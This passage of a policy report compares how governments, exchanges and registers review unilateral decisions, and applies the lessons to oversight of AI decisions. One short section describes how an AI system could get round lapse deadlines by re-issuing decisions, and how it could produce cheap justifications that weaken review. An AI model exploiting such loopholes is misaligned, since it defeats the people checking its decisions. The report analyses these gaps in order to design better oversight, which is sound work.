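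| Robodebt | Internal review and tribunal after the debt notice | Tribunal could cancel a debt but not stop the scheme | Tribunal, then Federal Court | Two years from the 2017 tribunal finding to the court ruling |
| MiDAS | Usually none beforehand; appeal afterwards | Poor notices kept people from appealing in time | Auditor and lawsuits | Nearly four years from launch to the end of the re-examination |

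The gap between correcting individual decisions and correcting the rule behind them grows with time. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly stops 100 benefit payments a month, and ten of the people affected each month win an appeal. After two years, reviewers have corrected 240 errors and 2,160 remain. Suppose instead that the office compares the first appeal rulings, finds that the errors had the same cause, switches off the rule after two months and re-examines all 200 wrongly stopped payments. If it catches 85 percent of the errors, 30 people are still without their money. This improvement comes from comparing the rulings and doesn't require better appeal reviewers.

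In the correction formula, C = r × d × u, r stays low when review depends on appeals alone, because most affected people never complain. A systematic re-examination raises r to nearly 1 for the cases it covers, but it may come so late that u has fallen. Delay reduces the value of a refund less than that of most other remedies. Michigan could still return a tax refund after three years, but Uber could not restore three years in which a driver might have been working.

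Michigan could do this because it had a list of its fraud findings to go through one by one, and because people outside the agency kept up the pressure. The Robodebt rulings were more useful than a list because they explained what was wrong with the method, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme was obliged to act on them. An agency could create that obligation, for example by requiring a named official to suspend a rule when several appeals succeed for the same reason, and to resume it only after someone has checked a sample of the cases nobody appealed.

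## How deadlines for later approval have worked in government and on exchanges

The closest evidence on how ratification deadlines work comes from outside AI. Governments have long let officials act alone in an emergency, as long as a judge or parliament approves the action within days or weeks. Stock exchanges give traders minutes to ask to have a trade cancelled if a computer made it at an absurd price. These systems differ in what happens if nobody rules in time, and in most of them the reviewer rarely refuses.

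### Urgent surveillance warrants in the UK

A British minister normally needs a judge's agreement before authorising the security service MI5 to tap a phone. In an urgent case, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the minister issue the warrant before informing a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner must approve or refuse the warrant by the end of the third working day after the day of issue.

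A refusal ends the urgent warrant, and the agency must stop acting under it as soon as it reasonably can. The minister cannot appeal to the head of the commissioners, as they could with an ordinary warrant. The Act sets no separate consequence for a late ruling, but an urgent warrant expires after five working days unless a commissioner approves its renewal.

Suppose MI5 starts listening to calls on a Monday and the commissioner refuses approval on Thursday. Everything MI5 did in between remains lawful. The commissioner can order it to destroy the recordings or limit their use, but the officers who listened still know what they heard.

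According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by the commissioners' own office, IPCO, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants in 2024 were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 warrants for "equipment interference", which mostly means hacking phones and computers. Commissioners refused one interception warrant and eight equipment warrants. The figures don't show how many of those nine were urgent, but even if all nine were, commissioners refused only about 1 percent of the 829 urgent warrants. The exact number probably exists, because IPCO asks agencies, in its guidance for statistical returns, to count refusals of urgent warrants separately.

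The interception figures don't support the worry that agencies will call a case urgent to avoid asking a judge first. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported 80 urgent warrants out of 3,059, for emergencies such as a threat to life within 24 hours or an imminent drugs delivery. IPCO's *Annual Report 2017* gives 341 urgent warrants. Most of the growth came before judges began approving these warrants in 2018, so calling a case urgent did not yet postpone a judge's check.

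The problem did occur with requests for phone and internet records. IPCO decides most of these requests in advance and aims to answer the most urgent ones it handles within six working hours. The share that applicants put in this category more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25 percent, and inspectors found that some public authorities were misusing it. After IPCO raised this with them, the share fell to 18 percent by November.

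In March 2020, as the pandemic threatened to leave too few commissioners at work, the government temporarily extended their deadline for urgent warrants from the third working day to the ninth. This prevented useful warrants from lapsing, but it also meant a bad one could run for longer.

### Emergency surveillance in the United States

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a secret court to approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance, notify a judge and apply for approval afterwards. Congress first allowed 24 hours for the application, then extended this to 72 hours and later to seven days.

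The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) limits how long surveillance can continue without a judge's approval. Under the U.S. Code's rule for a related power, surveillance ends when the agency has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses approval or when seven days have passed. If no approval follows, the government generally cannot use the information in court, except where someone's life is in danger, and the judge must normally notify any American named in the application. The government therefore loses something by acting without good grounds, although the judge can waive the notice.

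In 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate that he had authorised more than 170 emergency searches since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. Earlier attorneys general had authorised 47 in 20 years. The deadline for later approval had just become longer, but the attacks explain much of the increase, so the figures don't show whether the extra time encouraged officials to use the power.

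The public cannot calculate how often judges refuse to approve emergency operations after they start. The U.S. Code requires the government to tell Congress how many it started and how many the court later approved or denied. But the public report, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, covers applications of all kinds and doesn't have to list emergencies.

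Even the total number of refusals depends on who is counting. For 2016, the courts reported that the surveillance court had denied 8 of 1,485 applications and partly denied another 26, while the Justice Department reported no denials. *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA Denials* (FPRI, 2018) attributes the difference to the department counting only final applications, while the court's figures also included proposals that the government withdrew or changed after learning that a judge would not accept them.

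The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) describes how applications are reviewed before the court rules. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it and often phones the government with questions or concerns. Emergency applications are exempt from the seven-day requirement, so the court has less time to get them changed. At least three of the court's judges must live in the Washington area so that one can rule in time.

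### Pandemic regulations in the UK

During the pandemic, some British regulations lapsed unless Parliament approved them by a deadline, while others stood unless Parliament rejected them. Ministers imposed most restrictions through statutory instruments, which are regulations they sign under powers in an existing Act. The *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020), from the Hansard Society, a research group that studies Parliament, records 582 of these instruments up to 3 March 2022.

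Ministers made 118 of these regulations under the "made affirmative" procedure. These can take effect immediately, but they lapse unless the House of Commons, and usually the House of Lords, approves them within a set period, typically 28 or 40 days. Another 417 were "made negative" and stayed in force unless either House voted within 40 days to annul them. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* explains that if neither House does so, Parliament is treated as having consented.

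The lapse rule did produce debates, because ministers had to find time for a vote or lose the regulation. Under the stand rule, the regulation's opponents had to find the time. In the first year of the pandemic, 330 Covid regulations went through the negative procedure without a debate in Parliament.

Neither rule led to a rejection. The Commons last voted down a statutory instrument in 1979, and neither House rejected any of the pandemic regulations. The Hansard Society records one that lapsed, a change to the self-isolation rules, because officials failed to schedule the vote in time through a "clerical oversight". Ministers made a replacement in January 2022. In this case the lapse rule exposed an administrative mistake but did not lead to a review of the regulation's content.

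Votes also lagged behind changes in policy. Ministers amended the international travel rules more than 50 times before replacing them, and once changed the boundaries of a local lockdown in northern England twice in 12 hours. In March 2021 the Lords approved regulations that banned evictions until the end of that month. Four days later, ministers laid new regulations that extended the ban to the end of May. A vote on a rule that is about to change can do little more than register disapproval, particularly because Parliament generally cannot amend a statutory instrument.

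Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society pointed out in *Building on the Brady Amendment* (2020) that many regulations also arrived during the summer recess. Longer recesses don't count towards the deadline for approval, so a rule that a minister signs in late July can remain in force into the autumn without a vote. After MPs threatened to rebel in September 2020, the government promised to hold votes on significant national restrictions before they took effect, where possible. This gave MPs prior approval over the decisions they cared about most, and they voted on the second national lockdown for England on 4 November, the day before it began.

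When a regulation lapses, that does not undo what happened under it. A shop that had to close for four weeks does not recover the sales it lost if Parliament then fails to approve the closure.

In normal times, ministers seldom use the made affirmative procedure, under which an instrument lapses unless Parliament approves it by a deadline. The Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counts 7 made affirmative instruments in a later parliamentary session, compared with 270 made negative ones.

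### Reissued decrees in Italy

Italy has a stronger lapse rule. Under Article 77 of its constitution, the government may issue a decree with the force of law in an extraordinary case of necessity and urgency. Parliament then has 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law. If it does not, the decree loses effect from the day it was issued, although Parliament can pass a law to settle the legal effects of what was done under it.

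Governments avoided the deadline by replacing a decree that was about to lapse with another that had much the same content. The new decree started another 60-day period and usually preserved the effects of the first. Ten decrees in a row could keep a measure in force for about 20 months without Parliament approving it. During the 1994–1996 parliament, governments issued more than 700 decrees, many of them reissues, and Parliament converted fewer than one in five into law.

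The low conversion rate greatly overstates how often Parliament stopped a decree, because most of the decrees it had not approved were reissued under a new number. The retroactive lapse probably encouraged this. If officials have granted permits and signed contracts under a decree for two months, letting it lapse causes chaos, and reissuing it is easier.

In 1996 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that if Parliament had not converted a decree into law, the government could not reissue it with essentially the same content unless new grounds of urgency had arisen. The case concerned a long chain of waste-recycling decrees. The number of decrees dropped sharply after the ruling. Governments have since used other methods, such as moving the content of an expiring decree into a bill that converts a different decree, but Parliament at least has to vote on that bill.

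The surveillance laws restrict repeat attempts more directly. A British agency cannot renew an urgent warrant that a commissioner has refused to approve. If one judge of the US surveillance court denies an application, the government cannot take it to another judge.

### National emergencies in the United States

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets a recurring deadline for review but no consequence for missing it. A president who declares a national emergency gains special powers, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but the emergency continues even if they don't.

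Congress held none of these votes in the Act's first four decades. In that time, it should have reviewed the Iran emergency alone about 80 times. President Carter declared that emergency in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025.

Under the Act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president renews it, and a notice to Congress is enough to do so. This rule may end emergencies that a president has forgotten or no longer wants, but it can hardly restrain a president who wants to keep one.

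Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court struck down such votes in another case in 1983, Congress amended the Act to require the president to sign the resolution too. In practice, opponents of an emergency now need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions and the emergency continued. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature, a month before he had planned to end it himself.

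A legislature can change its own deadline for a vote. In March 2025 the House of Representatives adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the emergencies behind new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The rule suspended the deadline by which those same members would have had to vote.

### Cancelled trades on stock exchanges

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. There were so few buyers and sellers to match automated orders that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and their industry regulator agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent above or below the price at about 2:40. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

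Under rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, an exchange can undo a trade made at an obviously wrong price. A trader generally has 30 minutes to request a review, and if nobody does so and the exchange does not act itself, the trade stands. The deadline is short because the other party may already have sold the shares on. It also leaves traders little time to see how prices move before deciding whether to object, a kind of delay that DeMott describes in ratification.

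The exchanges could reverse so many trades in one evening because they compared two prices and applied a cut-off, without having to consider each trade individually. This can be harsh for trades near the cut-off. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold one for $17 bore the loss, although the same breakdown caused both sales.

Traders also objected that the exchanges had picked the 60 percent figure after the trades had taken place. In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved thresholds that traders could know in advance. For a single stock, the threshold was 10 percent for prices up to $25, 5 percent for prices above $25 and up to $50, and 3 percent for higher prices. For an event affecting 20 or more securities, it was 30 percent.

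The new rules were tested on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Although everyone agreed that the orders were a mistake, only six of the roughly 150 stocks involved had moved far enough in price for the exchange to cancel trades, and Knight lost more than $440 million. The threshold protected the people who had traded with Knight in good faith and gave every other firm a strong reason to test its software.

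Since 2013, regulators have also required US exchanges to block trades outside a price band before they happen. The band moves with the market, and exchanges must pause trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of the band. Exchanges still cancel some trades, but fewer trades now occur at absurd prices.

### How the regimes compare

The table covers the most recent or best-documented period for each regime.

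| Regime | Time limit | If nobody rules | Cases | Refused or reversed | Effects of the original act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK urgent warrants | Third working day | Warrant soon expires | 829 in 2024 | At most 9 | Remain lawful; commissioner can order material destroyed |
| US emergency surveillance | Seven days to apply (72 hours in 2003) | Lapses | More than 170 from September 2001 to early 2003 | Not public | Government mostly barred from using the material in court |
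| UK made affirmative regulations | Usually 28 or 40 days | Lapses | 118 during the pandemic | None; one lapsed by mistake | Not undone |
| UK made negative regulations | 40 days | Stands | 417 during the pandemic | None | Not undone |
| Italian decree-laws | 60 days | Lapses from the start | More than 700 in 1994–96 | Most not converted, but many reissued | Void unless Parliament or a new decree preserves them |
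| US national emergencies | Review every six months | Stands, if the president renews yearly | About 80 reviews due for Iran alone by 2019 | No review votes held in four decades | Not undone |
| Clearly erroneous trades | Usually 30 minutes to complain | Stands | Trades at least 60 percent off on 6 May 2010 | More than 20,000, all of them | Shares and money returned |

The clearest difference between lapse and stand rules is whether anyone reviews the decision. Under a lapse rule, British ministers had to bring 118 regulations to a vote. Under a stand rule, Congress ignored its legal duty to review emergencies for 40 years. However, reviewers who had to rule almost always approved.

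### Two readings of a low refusal rate

Critics see a refusal rate of 1 percent or less as a sign of rubber-stamping, while the reviewing bodies take it as a sign that officials prepare their cases carefully because they know somebody will check. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes its few refusals to careful applications and to the commissioners' own rigour. IPCO is hardly neutral, but the reviewing bodies' explanation is plausible, because officials who know that every case will be reviewed cannot gamble on escaping inspection, as cheaters do in the inspection game.

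Some of the best evidence that the surveillance court's review works as oversight is how often applications change without being refused. The court's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) reports that over three months, 24.4 percent of the matters before it underwent substantive changes after its questions or actions. Its judges are therefore doing more than signing applications, even if the Justice Department counts no denials.

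The equivalent British figures are less impressive. IPCO's *Annual Report 2022* records six refusals and seven applications that agencies withdrew after a commissioner's enquiries, so commissioners stopped about twice as many applications as they refused. They asked for clarification in 88 of the more than 10,000 cases they considered, or under 1 percent. The two countries' figures are not directly comparable, because officials in the British ministries send back weak applications before a commissioner sees them, and the American figure includes changes prompted by the court's staff. According to IPCO, British agencies also brief commissioners on unusual cases and get an informal opinion before they apply. But the British figures alone do not rule out the possibility that commissioners approve most warrants on trust.

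Changes to an application show that the reviewer read it, but not that the facts in it were true. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on a sample of surveillance applications that the FBI had prepared and the court had approved. His staff compared 25 of them with the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in every one. The department later judged nearly all of these minor. Still, the judges had no way to find them, because they saw only the government's account and the person under surveillance could not contradict it.

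The two readings are compatible, because a reviewer can be conscientious and still lack independent evidence. The right to demand documents helps reviewers get that evidence. In 2023 British commissioners learned that applications for certain overseas operations referred to assessments they had never seen. The foreign secretary refused to hand over the assessments. The head of the commissioners formally demanded them, and a new foreign secretary released them in September 2024, according to IPCO. The refusal was the first of its kind by any public authority, and it would have stood if the commissioners had accepted the summary they were offered.

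Neither reading fits the pandemic regulations well. A government with a majority rarely loses a Commons vote, and MPs who disliked one restriction could reject it only by rejecting everything else in the same regulation. Ministers may have dropped some proposals because they feared a rebellion, which would be a form of restraint, but that wouldn't show up in refusal figures. The best sign that MPs had some influence is that they got the government to promise them a vote before major restrictions took effect.

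### What carries over to AI

UK commissioners ruled on about three urgent warrants per working day in 2024. An AI system that makes 500 decisions a day would reach their total for the year within two days.

Cost is a similar obstacle. In 2024 IPCO authorised over 300,000 applications, mostly requests for phone and internet records, and carried out 393 inspections. Its budget was about £16 million, or roughly £50 per application. At that price, reviewing the 19 million posts that Facebook removed automatically in the EU in half a year would cost about £1 billion. A post is quicker to check than a surveillance request, but even at £5 each it would cost almost £100 million. IPCO is already under strain. Requests for phone and internet records rose by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, its budget for 2025/26 is about 4 percent lower, and it has warned that further cuts could mean slower decisions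 or less thorough inspections.

The exchanges' method works much better for large numbers of decisions. An office that discovers a fault could cancel every decision that shares a measurable feature, such as all suspensions where the payroll record matched the claimant's name but not the date of birth, without an official opening each file. This works only for errors that a simple rule can find, such as a wrong share price, and not for those such as an overlooked disability. Some people with a real error in their case would also not meet the rule's criteria, as happened to Knight Capital.

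Guaranteed review may do less to restrain decisions when an AI system makes them. An official who asks a minister for an urgent warrant must write out and sign the reasons, knowing that a judge will read them within days. That effort discourages weak requests. An AI system can produce a fluent justification for every decision with almost no effort, so requiring one would not prevent weak decisions. Review could still restrain the people who choose the system's rules and thresholds if one of them had to sign for each batch of decisions and explain the bad ones.

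The same loopholes apply to AI decisions, and software could exploit them faster than any government. A system that suspends a payment again as soon as the first suspension lapses would repeat the Italian practice of reissuing lapsed decrees, possibly without anyone intending it. To prevent this, an office could require new evidence before the system acts against the same person again on the same grounds. The office would also have to keep the system's operator from controlling the deadline. If the operator can extend it or renew its own decisions, as a US president can renew an emergency, only the decisions it no longer wants will lapse.

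An office also has to choose how far back a lapse applies. The Italian version works better for a suspended benefit, because the office can pay the missing money and remove the suspension from the claimant's record. It works less well when an AI agent has bought goods or granted permits, because other people will have relied on those actions. Neither version helps if the agent has disclosed a confidential file.

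## What public registers have achieved

Outsiders can check whether an office meets its ratification deadlines only if they can see the date of each decision and of each ruling on it. Supporters of public registers also hope that operators will be more careful if they know that journalists, auditors and politicians can read their records. Existing registers have given auditors useful material and helped change at least one law, but there is little evidence that they make operators decide differently.

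### What each kind of register reveals

Suppose the welfare office publishes both kinds of register. A journalist learns from the register of systems that the office matches payroll records by name, and she can ask why it doesn't compare dates of birth as well. If the office publishes the entry before it starts using the tool, her question could prevent the errors. She learns from the register of decisions that suspensions tripled in March and that one official confirmed 400 of them in an evening. She still can't tell which suspensions were wrong, because the public entries leave out the names and payslips.

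| What an outsider wants to know | Register of systems | Register of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the office use AI for this purpose? | Yes, if it registered the tool | Yes, if entries record automation |
| How many people has the system affected? | Rarely | Yes |
| Has the number of decisions surged? | No | Yes |
| Did reviewers examine the cases? | No | Sometimes, from time stamps |
| Was a particular decision wrong? | No | Only with the evidence behind it |
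| Whom did the system overlook? | No | No |

Both kinds of register depend on the operator to make the entries. A short register of systems may mean that an office uses little AI or that it has registered little of what it uses.

### The EU's record of moderation decisions

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or closes an account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the restriction and, where relevant, where and for how long it applies; the facts behind it; whether the platform used automated means; the law or platform rule applied and why the content falls under it; and how the user can object. The paper describes the statement as the most developed record of individual decisions with prescribed contents. Platforms also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database.

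The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in its latest 180-day period, or roughly 245 per second. Platforms described 43 percent of the decisions they reported as fully automated. A few marketplaces account for most of the volume, so this percentage is a poor guide to social media. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Maynard's *EU DSA*.

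Before the database existed, platforms mostly published totals for periods of six months or more. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because outsiders can follow individual decisions as platforms file them. But audits have found that platforms complete the form and often reveal little in it. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. Every platform met the formal requirements, but most left out important optional details.

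The largest audit, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. It found that the eight platforms still completed every required field, but Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. Platforms also relied heavily on "scope of platform service", a catch-all category covering anything from age limits to banned goods. On average, they chose it for 42.7 percent of statements in the database's first months and 41.0 percent in the later period.

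Tessa and colleagues examined whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They found no significant change, but could not tell whether platforms had taken no special measures or the form was too vague to show them. They then examined the eight most prominent spikes in the data. During one, on 29 September, Facebook's statements cited only a section of Meta's terms about what users may share and how they may behave.

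Researchers could connect only one spike to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn removed many comments for election misinformation, several weeks after users had posted them. The researchers could tell because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category for harm to elections and civic debate. The database can therefore show what a platform is doing if the platform picks an informative label, but platforms may legally pick a vague one.

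Some entries are wrong. On 10 May 2024 TikTok filed about 12,000 statements that dated its action to before the user published the content. These were only about 0.1 percent of TikTok's statements that day, but a researcher who searched for unusually fast decisions would collect all of them.

The statements also conflicted with platforms' own transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes earlier research in which Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in those reports but none in the database. The paper adds that the database form had no field for showing that a decision concerned an account rather than a post, so platforms had to choose "other" and explain in free text. The form may therefore explain some of the disagreement. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New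 DSA Rules*, the Commission has since matched the categories in platforms' reports to those in the database so that officials can compare the two.

X, formerly Twitter, had the least believable data. It reported that people made 99 percent of its decisions, with no delay between a post's publication and its removal. Most of these decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to find by hand. Tessa and colleagues could tell that this pattern was implausible without seeing any of the posts. In the Cigna case, nobody outside the company could calculate the 1.2 seconds per claim until journalists obtained internal records.

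Even a complete entry wouldn't show whether the platform's decision was right, because entries don't include the post. The database also leaves out harmful posts that a platform never acted on.

### Dutch and British registers of algorithms

The Dutch government created its algorithm register in response to the childcare benefits scandal. Two years after the launch, the Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that the register contained 2 percent of the government's impactful algorithms. The total number of such algorithms also had to be estimated, because nobody has a complete list. The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025. If all of them were impactful, the 2 percent estimate would imply a total of almost 34,000 impactful algorithms. By September 2025, the government reported 1,000 entries.

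Another widely cited figure, 5 percent, comes from a 2024 report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, described it as the share of the government's AI systems that were in the register, while senators in the Eerste Kamer described it as the share of high-risk systems. The lower house's description is probably right, because the auditors found that agencies had rated only 30 systems as high-risk, and 5 percent of 30 would be one and a half systems.

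The court also warned that agencies have an incentive to rate a system below high-risk, because the lower rating lets them avoid the strictest requirements of the EU AI Act. If a register covers only the riskiest systems, an agency can also use the lower rating to keep a system off the register.

Figures from individual agencies are more reliable because each has counted its own algorithms. The Dutch government reported that in 2025 the tax office had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms, which led to 35 published entries after it grouped similar ones. The government also reported that the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published 9 of the 38 algorithms it had identified. The benefits office, whose scandal gave rise to the register, planned to finish its entries in 2026, a year after the tax office and customs.

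Dutch agencies mostly faced no legal penalty for leaving an algorithm out of the public register. According to the Dutch government, in late 2025 the responsible ministry was still only encouraging them to publish while it studied a stronger legal duty.

UK public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe a tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions in a public register. The government made this compulsory for all central departments from 6 February 2024, but few complied at first. *How is AI being used in UK government*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, counts only two new records in 2024 before the Guardian reported on the missing records in November. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then admitted to the newspaper that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough.

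The UK government published a batch of new records on 17 December. Officials had told the Guardian that some records were due shortly, so its article may have sped up publication without causing it. The number of records passed 70 in May 2025 and reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

Departments also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the eligible tools they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to departments. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Nobody can therefore calculate what share of the government's tools the 125 records represent.

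*Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, notes that many high-risk systems that British campaigners had identified were still missing from the UK register. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets an organisation withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. An organisation could withhold information about a fraud-detection tool on all three grounds, even though a false accusation of fraud can seriously harm someone.

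New York State's inventory may also be incomplete. It listed 19 programs from 13 agencies, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The state's technology director guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be", according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026).

### The American duty to report executive agreements

The United States has a much older register of unilateral decisions. Presidents make most international agreements without the Senate's consent, and these "executive agreements" bind the country as soon as they enter into force. After discovering secret military deals, Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, which required the State Department to send Congress each agreement within 60 days of entry into force. The deadline is only for reporting, and an agreement stands whether or not Congress reads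 it.

For decades nobody outside government could check how well the reporting of executive agreements to Congress worked. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued the State Department for the memos that accompany each report and obtained 5,689 of them, dating from 1989 to 2017. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they compare the memos with three databases of agreements. Of the 8,050 agreements in the combined data, 2,361, or 29 percent, had no memo. One of these was a 2014 security agreement that kept almost 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan.

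The 29 percent probably includes some agreements that the government illegally failed to report, since agencies sometimes conclude agreements without telling the State Department. Among agreements on finance, trade and investment, 45 percent had no memo, compared with 17 percent for defence. But the 29 percent also includes agreements that had reached Congress and whose paperwork the department had lost or misfiled, as officials said of the Afghan agreement. Others may have been treaties or non-binding documents, which the Act did not cover.

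The public saw even less than Congress did. The State Department's public database contained only 31 percent of the agreements in the memos, while HeinOnline, a commercial service, had 83 percent. The department's lawyers told the researchers that they considered HeinOnline more reliable than their own database.

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) add, in a shorter article with the same title, that almost a fifth of the memos cited legal authorities that offered no plausible support for the agreement. They judge that Congress was failing to oversee the process, even though it had received these memos for years, as the law required.

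In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026), a law professor who once worked in the department's treaty office, credits the study and a related article by the same authors with leading Congress to reform the Act. Since September 2023 the department has had to report every month, include important non-binding deals, explain the legal authority for each deal, and publish most texts within 120 days.

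The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first 18 months in *International Commitments* (2026). It found that the department had reported 311 agreements and non-binding deals, 90 of them late. Hollis counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding deals, which the old law would not have required the department to report.

More documents are also reaching the public. GAO estimated that the department had published 86 percent of the documents it had to publish, but only 53 percent on time. Counting exempt documents, about a quarter of the total, as unpublished would lower the overall share to about 65 percent. That is still twice the earlier 31 percent, although the new figure includes non-binding deals, which the department publishes more reliably.

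The explanations of legal authority are less useful because the department used the same paragraph about the president's power over foreign affairs for every non-binding deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), this was still true in July 2026, for deals as different as a memorandum with Iran and an understanding with Poland about foreign disinformation.

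The website is also hard to use. Texts and legal explanations are spread across four pages that can't be searched together, and by April 2026 a reader looking for a particular non-binding deal might have had to open 54 files. Hollis writes that compliance has worsened since GAO's audit period ended in March 2025. The legal publication Lawfare has sued the government over agreements it has not published or explained.

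### Counting overrides in a company

In 2026 a former Google DeepMind employee posted a framework for government AI contracts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. It combines review deadlines with a yearly count of the cases in which management ignored the reviewers. Under its standards for companies that sell AI to the police, the military or intelligence agencies, a person must control each decision to use force against a target, and the AI may not turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already under investigation.

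A seven-member body, including at least four AI researchers, would check contracts against these standards. Most contracts, such as those for translation or logistics, would start immediately, and the body would review them within 15 business days. Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would need a review first, which could take ten business days, with an extension of up to ten more. If the body made no adverse finding and requested no extension by the deadline, the contract could go ahead by default.

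The body could not block a contract. After an adverse finding, the chief executive or chief scientist could fix the problem or explain in writing why the company was going ahead anyway. The number of these overrides would appear in a yearly report to all staff who work on the relevant AI systems. Management could abolish the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

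Staff could also act on the information. An employee could ask whether her project complied with the standards and get an answer within ten business days. If management had overridden a finding, the company could not require her to keep working on the project. For a company that competes for AI researchers, the prospect of staff refusing to work on a project may be a bigger deterrent than embarrassment.

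The main weakness is that staff would see how often management overrode the reviewers but not the reviewers' reasoning, which the framework keeps confidential on legal grounds. If the count were zero, it could mean that contracts complied, that management accepted the reviewers' objections, or that the body was too busy to find any problems. Members would get at least a fifth of their working time for the task, so seven members could amount to as few as 1.4 full-time reviewers, plus support staff.

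The framework also reviews contracts, not individual AI decisions. If the body approved a system for screening travellers and the system flagged a million people, the yearly report would list none of them. The framework was proposed as a starting point, and according to the proposal, no major cloud provider had adopted anything comparable.

### Does publicity restrain anyone?

In the deterrence model, a register can raise the chance of detection if it contains evidence of the violation and somebody reads it. It can raise the penalty only if readers, or people they can alert, are able to penalize the operator.

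| Register | Known readers | Who can impose a cost | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Researchers, the Commission | Commission, through investigations and fines | The posts themselves; harmful posts left up |
| Dutch register | Politicians, supervisors, researchers | Parliament, by putting pressure on ministers | Many known algorithms |
| UK standard | Journalists, campaigners, researchers | Ministers and Parliament | Exempt tools; many tools outside departments |
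| US executive agreements | Legal scholars, auditors, Congress | Congress, by withholding money | Non-binding defence and intelligence deals |
| Proposed company framework | Staff | Employees who refuse to work on a project | The reviewers' reasoning |

The known readers of the registers do not include the people affected by the decisions. Dutch senators doubted that citizens could find their country's register, although the government says that supervisors and researchers increasingly use it. In March 2026 Britain's Government Digital Service evaluated whether its records improve public understanding and trust, but its progress report, *Working in the open*, gives no results. Someone whose post a platform has removed needs a register less because she receives her own statement of reasons. The database of these statements could show her whether the platform has done the same to thousands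 of others, but only if she, or someone acting for her, can search it. Maynard gives its size as four terabytes in *DSA Statements of Reasons*.

X's case comes closest to testing whether publicity alone improves an operator's behaviour. Researchers pointed out inconsistencies in X's data soon after the database opened, and in December 2023 the Commission began formal proceedings against X, partly over lack of transparency. Tessa and colleagues compared X's early statements with those from 2024 and found no significant change in how much automation X reported. This comparison tests only the honesty of X's reporting, which should be easier to improve than its moderation.

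Publicity has worked better when somebody followed it up. After a 1976 audit exposed weaknesses in the reporting of executive agreements, the State Department clarified its rules and reporting improved, according to GAO's *Reporting of U.S. International Agreements by Executive Agencies Has Improved* (1978). The improvement didn't last. Hollis explains that officials neglect reporting because they build careers by negotiating agreements and get no credit for filing them.

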